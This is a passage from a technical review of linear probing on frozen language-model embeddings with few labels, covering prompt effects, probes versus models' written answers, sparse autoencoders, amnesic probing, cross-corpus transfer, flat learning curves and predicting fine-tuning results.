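The prompt adds nine points with 64 labels and about one with 8,192. On six other datasets that were not used to develop the paper's main method, it added 5.8 points with 512 labels and 2.5 with 8,192. These label counts exclude up to 1,024 extra labels that both probes used to tune the penalty. A team with only 64 labels therefore could not reproduce the results in the first column, although the comparison within that column is fair.

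At 64 labels, the frozen model's own predictions for the blank were right 87.3% of the time after a simple calibration, slightly better than the prompted probe. Much of the prompt's benefit with this few labels therefore comes from what the model already associates with words like "great", which the plain probe has to learn from labels.

Buckmann and Hill found a similar benefit from complete instructions with Llama 2 7B. Adding a random string of characters after the bare sentence did no better than the bare sentence alone, so the content of the instruction seems to matter in their set-up, not just the extra tokens. Instructions also concentrated the variance among embeddings in fewer directions. The ten strongest directions accounted for a median of 63% of it with instructions and 39% without. If the label varies along those directions, a probe should need fewer examples to find it, as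 the account of strong and weak patterns predicts.

Besides the budget, two differences could explain why Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy found no consistent effect. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens, while the other two studies used only the vector at the position where the model would give its answer. They also used the smaller versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Testing their 26 templates at 64 labels, with both averaged and single-position vectors, would help separate these explanations.

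### A few dozen labels against the model's written answer

A team using a generative model could skip the probe and ask the model whether a comment is toxic. Buckmann and Hill compared the two approaches on 17 tasks with two to four classes, six of which are shown in the table. The first four columns of figures give a probe's accuracy on Llama 2 7B embeddings after training on different numbers of labels. The last two give the accuracy of written answers from Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 when prompted without examples.

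| Task | 10 | 30 | 100 | 400 | Llama 2's answer | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | .86 | .93 | .97 | .99 | .68 | .72 |
| Stance on atheism | .67 | .72 | .77 | .82 | .24 | .47 |
| Financial news | .72 | .77 | .81 | .84 | .31 | .82 |
| Offensive tweets | .58 | .64 | .67 | .72 | .60 | .70 |
| Movie reviews | .85 | .89 | .90 | .91 | .89 | .92 |
| Central banking | .46 | .53 | .58 | .63 | .43 | .67 |
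| Mean of all 17 | .69 | .75 | .80 | .83 | .62 | .77 |

With ten labels, the probe beat Llama 2's own answers on nine of the 17 tasks. With more labels, its average accuracy passed GPT-4's on 13 tasks, for most of them with no more than 60 to 75 labels per class. Without instructions in the prompt, it passed GPT-4 on only eight. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models are much stronger, so the last column is an outdated measure of what prompting can do. The comparison with Llama 2's own answers is more informative about the embedding.

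Buckmann and Hill explain why a probe can outperform the written answers of the model whose embeddings it uses. When the model answers a yes-or-no question, its output layer scores both words, and the higher score determines the answer. The scores may contain useful information but have a bad threshold, so that the model says "yes" too often. A probe trained on the two scores alone can correct the threshold, and it clearly outperformed the written answers on several tasks. A probe trained on the whole embedding did better still, because it can also use differences between texts that don't affect those two scores.

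Buckmann and Hill argue that ten labels can suffice in 4,096 dimensions because the coordinates are strongly correlated. If they were random and unrelated, and there were n examples of each of two classes, the expected number of coordinates that separated the classes perfectly by chance would be

4,096 × 2(n!)² / (2n)!

With five examples per class, this is about 33. A method that looked for one good coordinate would often pick a useless one, but an L2-regularised probe can spread its weight over many coordinates that vary together.

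Model size made little difference in this study. With 100 labels, mean accuracy was 0.80 for Llama 2 7B and 0.79 for the 13-billion-parameter version and Zephyr, a newer model with 3 billion parameters. Two dedicated embedding models, BGE and OpenAI's ada-002, reached 0.73 and 0.75. Prompting with two to five labelled examples per class consistently beat a probe trained on the same number of examples on only two of the six tasks.

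### Reading economic statistics from embeddings

The approach also works for numbers. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, prompted language models with unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They compared each model's written completion with the estimate from a linear probe on the last token's vector. Since the target was a number, they used ridge regression instead of logistic regression. Their data covered 3,142 US counties, 1,986 US companies, and regions of Germany, the UK and the EU, with seven to thirteen variables each.

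They scored both methods by the Spearman rank correlation between estimated and true values. For the regions, they split the data by group, so no US state had counties in both the training and test sets. This prevented a probe from scoring well just by learning which states are rich.

The learning curves for Llama 3 8B often levelled off after a small number of labels. With 50 labelled examples, the probe was more accurate than the model's written answers on nearly all variables. The main exceptions were common statistics such as population, where the model wrote the exact figure for many counties and the probe was less accurate. For rarer statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the written answers clustered on a few values while the probe's estimates varied more smoothly.

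In further tests on the US data with far more labels, probes improved steadily as models grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters. At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes averaged 16 points higher in correlation than the written answers. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary model it was built from, but it was not consistently more accurate. A probe on the ordinary model was more accurate than either model's written answers on most variables.

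Buckmann and colleagues conclude that language models "know more than they say". Their results are good evidence that the embeddings contain usable information about these statistics. They are weaker evidence that a model stores anything like a figure for overdue mortgages in each county, because a probe could estimate that figure from related facts, such as how poor the county is. The comparison with the model's written answers is also uneven, because the probe was given labels and the model answered without them.

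Another of their experiments partly removes that advantage. They trained a small neural network on true values for other variables and on the model's own written answers for the target variable. Although the training data included no true values for the target variable, the network beat the written answers by 7.2 points on average. A linear model did only slightly worse than the network. Labels for the target variable therefore cannot explain the whole advantage of using embeddings.

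### Rewriting the text before embedding it

For long documents, the input can matter more than the embedding model. In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026), Demirel, Shi and colleagues predicted 15 clinical outcomes, such as a long hospital stay or a low sodium result, from patients' records. They converted each record to text, embedded it with the frozen model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and trained L2-regularised logistic regression on the embeddings, using from 10 examples per class up to the full training set.

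The embedding model and the type of probe stayed the same, and only the text changed. In one version, a second language model, GPT5-Mini, filled in a standard template for each task. In another, it summarised and weighed each patient's risk factors. The table gives average AUCs, including that of CLMBR-T, a specialised model pre-trained on the records of 2.57 million patients.

| Input to the probe | 10 per class | All labels |
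|---|---|---|
| Full record, embedded | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Completed template, embedded | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Interpretive summary, embedded | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| CLMBR-T vectors | about 0.60 | 0.73 |

The summaries did as well with ten examples per class as the full records did with all the labels. When Demirel and colleagues removed the interpretive language from the summaries and kept the facts, performance fell noticeably with few labels but hardly at all with the full training set. Phrases such as "elevated prior risk" seem to supply some of the information that labels would otherwise provide. The curve therefore starts high because of GPT5-Mini's medical knowledge as well as the quality of Qwen's embeddings.

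Designing the templates required labels that the training-set sizes don't count. GPT5-Mini designed each template after reading 40 patients' records, half from each class, which is twice as many labelled patients as the smallest training set contains. A template written without any examples did worse but still beat the full records. The summaries required no labels, since GPT5-Mini wrote them without seeing the outcomes.

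CLMBR-T, a specialised model, was pre-trained on records from the same source as the test patients, yet with few labels it did no better than a general embedding model reading the full record. On outcomes such as intensive-care transfer and readmission, it scored below the summaries with ten examples per class (0.69 against 0.75) but above them with all the labels (0.82 against 0.80). However, CLMBR-T reads medical codes instead of text and differs in many other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of specialised pre-training.

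### Sparse autoencoders with few labels

Another idea is to transform the embedding with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts it into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. If one were active mainly on insults, a probe might need only a few labels to find it.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 two-class datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B, with a replication on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples. Their autoencoders had about 16,000 to a million features. For each dataset, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes in the training data, and trained logistic regression on those.

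Picking the best autoencoder on the test data would have overstated the method's performance, so they simulated a practitioner choosing from a set of tools. The basic set contained five ordinary classifiers trained on the model's raw vectors, including L2-regularised logistic regression. For each dataset, they chose the tool with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They then added the autoencoder probes to the set and repeated the process.

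The additional tools brought no meaningful average improvement at any training-set size, even though the selection procedure chose an autoencoder probe for up to 40 datasets at some settings. With very few labels, choosing among more tools adds noise that could hide a small benefit. A hidden benefit is unlikely to be large, though, because the autoencoder probes did worse on average than plain logistic regression in a direct comparison.

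Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the comparison was too weak, and found that the result depended on how the probes pooled tokens. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. They won on 19.6% when they used each feature's highest value over all tokens while the ordinary probes still read only the last one. That fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, using weights learned from the data.

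In September 2026, *Beyond Token Scale* compared sparse autoencoders with each other, using learning curves for Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model released that year. The task was to assign scientific papers to one of eight fields, using 1 to 256 labelled papers per field. The area under each curve was calculated on a logarithmic axis, so budgets of 16 labels per field or fewer made up half the axis.

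An autoencoder trained to predict the average vector of a neighbouring passage from the same document had the largest area. The others wholly or partly reconstructed their own input. Two passages from one paper share a subject more than they share exact wording, so this training favours features that track the subject, which the task requires. The result shows that an autoencoder's training objective can affect how easily a probe learns from it. The classification test compares the autoencoders only with each other, not with a probe on Qwen's raw vectors, so the result does not overturn the findings of Kantamneni and colleagues.

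### Which findings extend beyond BERT

The most widely repeated finding is that helpful text in the model's input improves results most when labels are scarce. It appears with RoBERTa-large, Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Demirel and colleagues found that rewritten records also outperformed the originals with three other embedding models. The negative result on prompt relevance comes from smaller models, probably with many more labels, so it does not contradict this finding.

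Probes also outperform written answers across several model families, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Both studies that report this come from overlapping teams at the Bank of England, and the learning curves cover only models of up to 13 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot access the hidden vectors of the leading commercial models, so it is unknown whether probes have the same advantage there. The evidence that sparse autoencoders do not reduce the need for labels comes from two models of similar size, but from far more datasets than any other result here.

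The effect of model size is unsettled. Larger models gave better probes for economic statistics but not for sentence classification, plausibly because a larger model stores more facts about obscure counties, whereas a model with 3 billion parameters is already large enough to recognise clickbait.

The findings about pre-training text come from BERT alone. These include the success of small specialised corpora, the further gain from adding general text, and the correlation with n-gram overlap. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni point out that their method requires pre-training many models, which would take too much computation with very large ones. A general model today is trained on far more than BERT's 3.3 billion words, probably including many forums, so the moderators' own posts might improve it less than they improved BERT.

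## What a learning curve cannot show about a model

A learning curve shows how well a probe did. Further evidence is needed to draw other conclusions, for instance that the model relies on the probed information, lacks it, or will do well after fine-tuning.

### Decodable information and used information

With 100 labels, a probe on the forum's embedding A correctly classifies about 82% of comments, so toxicity can be decoded from the embedding. The model uses that information only if changing it would change the model's output, and its later layers may not use the direction the probe found.

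*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), an early test of this difference, compared networks trained on tasks that require a grammatical property, such as tense, with networks trained on tasks that do not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove the property from the model's vectors and see whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's vectors, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. With the original vectors, that layer was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. All figures below are percentages except the number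 of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
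| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found phrase boundaries easily, but deleting the information about them did not lower BERT's word-prediction accuracy when the input included the word to be predicted. When the researchers masked that word, as in BERT's pre-training, deleting information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little.

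Elazar and colleagues report almost no rank correlation (0.09) between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction, but this result depends on using raw accuracy. The probe for type of name has the highest accuracy in their table, yet always guessing the most common label is almost as accurate. Subtracting each property's baseline from its accuracy raises the correlation to 0.77. Neither correlation is statistically significant with only six properties, and measured importance also depends on how many of BERT's 768 directions the researchers deleted. The study is weak evidence that probe accuracy is unrelated to use, but good evidence that decodable information can go unused, a limitation of probing that was well known by the time Yonatan Belinkov surveyed the method in 2022.

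In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether probe results match what a model writes. They gave models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen 2.5 families five yes-or-no tasks with 5,000 examples each, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical or whether it contained a stereotype. Each prompt contained either four solved examples or an instruction placed before or after the text to be judged. At every layer, they trained one linear probe on the average vector of the text's tokens and another on the average vector of the answer's tokens. Both predicted the correct judgement.

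Across models, tasks and prompts, the accuracy of the probes on the text had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of −0.15 with the accuracy of the models' written answers. The correlation was 0.62 for the probes on the answer tokens. Low-annotation probing usually averages the vectors of the text, so its results are closer to those of the text probes. A model may answer wrongly when someone asks whether a comment is toxic, even if toxicity is easy to learn from the comment's embedding.

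The correlation of −0.15 comes from pooling very different tasks. Within each task, the probes on the text correlated weakly but positively with the written answers across individual examples, from 0.15 to 0.37. The correlation of 0.62 is probably too high, because the answer tokens are the model's own "yes" or "no", and a probe on them may partly be detecting the answer itself. This probe agreed most with the written answers in the earliest layers, where a token's vector still mostly identifies the token.

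Waldis and colleagues also tested the cause by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a token draws on earlier tokens. Written accuracy fell by 4.0 points when they blocked only the text's tokens from drawing on the instruction, and by 58.0 points when they blocked all later tokens from doing so. Probe accuracy on the text fell by only 0.8 points in both cases, so it would be almost the same whether or not the model could still do the task.

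The 58-point fall overstates how much the model's judgement suffered. Written accuracy fell from about 66% to about 8%, far below the 50% expected from random yes-or-no answers, so most replies were probably no longer a plain "yes" or "no". Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the instruction may remove cues about the answer's format, and treat the 58 points as an upper bound. The smaller average also hides differences between tasks. Preventing the text from drawing on the instruction lowered accuracy by 13 points on grammar but raised it by 6 points on questions about where characters in a story had put things.

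If a network has its own classification layer, a check that takes less work is to compare that layer's accuracy with a probe's. Chou and colleagues do this on the same vectors and data split. If the probe is more accurate, the vectors contain information that the classification layer does not use.

### Has the probe found the named property?

If most of the forum's toxic comments come from one thread about football, a probe can score well by detecting football. This is more likely with few labels, because a probe learns the strongest patterns in the embeddings first, and topic is often a stronger pattern than tone. Testing on comments from the same collection will not reveal the mistake, because football and toxicity are correlated there too.

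Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested for this with 6,049 essays by language learners. The essays came from nine corpora in seven languages, each with a proficiency level from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). The researchers trained five kinds of probe on embeddings from seven models. They tested them first on other essays from the same corpora, then on a corpus left out of training. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

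QWK = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays at level i that the probe places at level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if predictions and levels were unrelated. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. Mistaking B1 for B2 adds 1 to the error, while mistaking A1 for C adds 16.

Average QWK fell from 0.587 within corpora to 0.379 on held-out ones. A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the embeddings' lead shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Averaging the paper's printed scores gives 0.36 for held-out corpora instead of 0.379, which would make the lead smaller still. Neural probes also failed to transfer, so the probe's linearity was not the main problem.

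The ranking of the embeddings also changed. The table gives averages over all probes and layers.

| Embedding model | Same corpora | Held-out corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 0.626 | 0.384 |
| Qwen3-Embedding 4B | 0.661 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 0.643 | 0.352 |
| E5-Large | 0.601 | 0.420 |

Of these four embeddings, E5-Large ranks last on familiar corpora but first on new ones, so an experimenter who tested only on familiar corpora would have rejected the one that transferred best.

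A probe could predict an essay's level partly from its corpus or topic. In the Italian corpus, 775 of 806 essays are at A2 or B1, whereas in one English corpus 373 of 488 are at B2 or above. A classifier that recognised only an essay's corpus and predicted that corpus's rounded average level would have a QWK of about 0.23 on the pooled essays. Exam questions also differ between levels, so an essay's topic can reveal its level.

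Some of the fall probably comes from the scoring. A high QWK is hard to reach when nearly all the essays in a test corpus are at two neighbouring levels, even for a probe that measures proficiency well. The fairest comparison would test both kinds of probe on the same essays.

A low-annotation study can check for transfer by also scoring every probe on a second corpus. Here are invented accuracies for the forum's two embeddings. All training labels come from the forum, and half the comments in each test set are toxic.

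| Forum labels for training | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding A, same forum | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Embedding A, second forum | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| Embedding B, same forum | 66% | 76% | 85% |
| Embedding B, second forum | 62% | 70% | 78% |

With embedding A, extra labels improve accuracy on the first forum but hardly at all on the second. This suggests that the probe relies on a cue specific to the first forum, but the second forum might also be harder. The experimenter can check by training another probe on labels from the second forum. If that probe reaches 85% with embedding A, the embedding contains what the task needs, and the first forum's labels led the original probe to the wrong direction. If it also stops near 62%, the cause is the second forum or the embedding.

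Moderators who use the filter only on their own forum may not care which cue it uses, as long as the cue keeps working. They should still test the filter on later comments, because a cue that depends on the football thread will stop working when the thread ends.

An experimenter can also hold out one type of example from a single dataset. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, wrote 200 pairs of sentences that differ in moral status, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. Each pair varied the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. Probes on OLMo-2 1B, trained on three of these four types and tested on the fourth, averaged 84.8% accuracy. A bag-of-words classifier got 59.8%.

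The bag-of-words baseline is too weak to establish Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that the model derives moral status from context. Unlike the baseline, a probe on embeddings can use words missing from its training set, so it could transfer just by detecting unpleasant words, without combining them with the rest of the sentence. Averaged GloVe vectors would be a better baseline.

### What a flat curve can mean

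Suppose a curve stays near chance from 100 to 1,000 labels. Missing information is only one possible cause, and often the least likely.

The labels are a good place to start. If a fraction η of test labels are wrong at random, a two-class probe with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η

If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a probe that is really 90% accurate scores only 74%. Wrong training labels also weaken the pattern the probe has to find. As a rough guide, when a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the probe needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many when η is 0.2. Having a second person relabel a hundred comments would expose the problem, because two annotators who each make independent mistakes on 20% of comments agree on only 68%.

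A curve may also be flat because the budget is too small. Training on far more labels, borrowed from a public dataset if necessary, tests this directly. Another check is to draw a curve, with the same class balance and budgets, for a property that the embedding surely contains, such as whether a comment is about sport. If that curve is flat too, the fault is probably in the experimental set-up.

A flat curve may also come from a poor choice of layer or pooling rule. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares layers, and different points within each layer, in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Using a normalised vector from 60% of the way through the model, instead of the final output, raised average accuracy on a multilingual benchmark by 2.44 points. A gain of that size would rarely turn a flat curve into a rising one. Pooling could matter more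 if the label depends on one word, because averaging over all tokens dilutes that word's effect. The experimenter can instead try the last token, or the highest value of each coordinate over all tokens, and choose between them using only training labels.

A linear probe also fails when a label depends on a combination of two features but on neither alone, as in the parity example. Harsh words may be friendly in a joking tone, for instance, and kind words may be hostile in a mocking one. A small neural network could learn the combination, so the experimenter should train one on the same labels, with a control task to check for memorisation. This may not help, since accuracy changed only slightly when Waldis and colleagues added one or two hidden layers to their probes. They also found that 100 to 200 examples were enough to reveal stable patterns across layers.

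The same causes can explain a curve that rises and then stops early. In an early phase of OLMo-2 1B's training, Reblitz-Richardson's probes for moral status in context levelled off at 77%. She could not tell whether the model or the method set this limit, and proposed repeating the test on larger models. Her results partly resolve the question, because they show that linear probes on averaged vectors can exceed 77% on a model of this size. The 77% is an average over all 16 layers, and the same kind of probe reached 85.8% at the best layer of the finished model.

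It is hard to prove that an embedding lacks the information needed for a label, because embeddings almost always keep different texts distinct. However, the text itself may lack that information. For example, whether "Sure you did" is an insult depends on the comment before it. If careful readers cannot label comments without seeing the thread, no embedding of the comment alone will be enough. When every probe fails on comments that careful readers can label without the thread, the experimenter can conclude only that those probes could not extract the information with that many labels.

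### Predicting results after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's embeddings and may change how models rank, so low-annotation probes of frozen models may not show which one to fine-tune. Waldis and colleagues found that probes on the text gave nearly identical results for base models and versions trained to follow instructions, even though the instruction-trained versions wrote much better answers.

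The most direct evidence that probes can predict fine-tuning performance comes from Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*. They probed 25 models for seven grammatical and semantic properties at each of 12 layers, which gave 84 scores per model. They used regression on these scores to predict each model's accuracy after fine-tuning on six other tasks, such as detecting paraphrases. With the best three scores for each task, the prediction error was 42% to 81% lower than with three random numbers.

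The reported results overstate how well probes would work in practice. For each task, the researchers reported the best of the 95,284 possible sets of three scores chosen from 84. Some of these sets will fit 25 models well by luck, and the researchers did not run the same search for the random baseline. The models were also not very independent, since 20 of them were deliberately damaged versions of the other five. On one task, RoBERTa and its damaged versions all scored above 90% while most others scored around 80%, so a regression could do well just by separating the RoBERTa models from the rest.

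Zhu and colleagues also report results without this search, using all 12 layers for one property at a time. Error fell by 38% to 43% on average over the six tasks. But the baseline was a regression that fit 12 random numbers to 20 models in each round of cross-validation, which makes very poor predictions. Predicting the average accuracy would reduce its error by about 42%, by the standard formula for unrelated Gaussian features. The reduction was larger than that for every property on judging grammaticality and matching duplicate questions, but for none on textual entailment. Probe scores therefore seem to help on some tasks, but by much less than the headline figures.

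Later evidence is stronger but concerns a different question. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) studied 70 kinds of fact, such as which continent a place is in. For each of 11 models, they first trained linear probes on the model's vectors to predict the answers. They then replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so that Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". Finally, they fine-tuned each model on some of the places and tested whether it gave the right new word for the others.

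Within each model, probe accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy after fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the number of answers and examples, how common the places were in pre-training text, and how well the model recalled the original facts. Recall alone correlated at only 0.63 to 0.74 with accuracy after fine-tuning. The probes used the same examples as the fine-tuning, in some cases as few as 25, so the setup is close to low-annotation probing.

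The probe and the fine-tuned model had to divide the places into the same groups, which makes the high correlation less surprising. Each correlation is also calculated across 70 tasks for one model. This is good evidence that probes can predict which tasks a model will learn easily, but a team choosing a model needs to compare several models on one task.

Image research gives some indirect support for using probes to choose models. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues, 2019) used linear probe accuracy to guide changes to an image network, which raised that accuracy from 48.7% to 71.5%. The improved network also did well with 1% of the labels and when transferred to object detection. Those results came from separate tests, though, and one successful network does not show that probes would rank several networks correctly.

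*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trains a nearly frozen model and a fully fine-tuned one on the same task, then calculates what share of the fine-tuned model's gain over chance the nearly frozen one achieves. A team can do the same with its two or three best candidates. If fine-tuning improves each by a similar amount, the probe ranking will probably hold.

### When every embedding scores high

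A learning curve cannot separate good embeddings when the task is too easy at the label budgets tested, a problem called saturation. On the clickbait task in Buckmann and Hill's study, probes on Llama 2 reached 97% accuracy with 100 labels. A curve that starts there can rise by at most three percentage points, and the curves for other good embeddings will have almost the same area under them.

Reblitz-Richardson met this problem when she followed OLMo-2 1B through 36,000 steps of pre-training. Her probes distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy reached 94% by step 4,000 and was 95% at the end. She therefore proposed measuring fragility, by adding random noise to the test embeddings until the probe fails:

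σ* = the smallest σ at which accuracy on x + ε falls below 0.6, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

A low σ* means the embedding is fragile. The noise moves a sentence towards or away from the probe's boundary by a random distance with standard deviation σ. A sentence at distance m on the correct side therefore stays there with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all sentences were at the same distance, σ* would be about 4m. Fragility can thus distinguish two embeddings even when probes on both have perfect accuracy, if sentences lie farther from the boundary in one than in the other.

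However, distance also depends on scale. Multiplying every number in an embedding by ten multiplies σ* by ten without separating the classes any better. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of the numbers grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. After accuracy levelled off, raw σ* fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which looked like a large hidden change. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer to a common size, σ* rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0.

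One difference remained after the correction. She fine-tuned an early version of the model on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin's writings. Probe accuracy was 74% or 75% each time. After rescaling, σ* was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two texts. The 95% interval for the difference between the repeated statements and the fables and fairy tales was 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

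Fragility is a promising but unproven remedy for saturation. At 75%, accuracy was far below its ceiling, and in the experiment where accuracy was saturated, the corrected measure was flat too, perhaps because little changed in those later steps. *Output Dilution* (2026) extends the method to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and measures each component's natural scale as well as its tolerance for noise.

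Low-annotation probing offers simpler remedies when embeddings are tied. The experimenter can start at ten labels instead of 100, or plot log loss instead of accuracy. Testing on a second corpus may also reveal a difference. If the embeddings remain tied, the experimenter can choose between them by cost or speed.

### Claims and the tests they need

| Claim based on a learning curve | Additional test |
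|---|---|
| The model uses this property when it answers. | Delete the directions the probe relies on and measure the change in the answers. Delete the same number of random directions as a control. |
| The probe detects toxicity, not a cue that happens to accompany it. | Score the probe on a second corpus, and compare it with a probe trained there. |
| The embedding lacks the information. | Relabel a sample, then try more labels, other layers and pooling rules, and a nonlinear probe. Check that readers can label the text from the same input. |
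| The model with the larger area will be better after fine-tuning. | Fine-tune the leading candidates on the planned number of labels, with several random seeds. |
| Embeddings with equally high scores are equally good. | Use smaller budgets, log loss or a harder test set. If testing with noise, first rescale the embeddings to a common size. |
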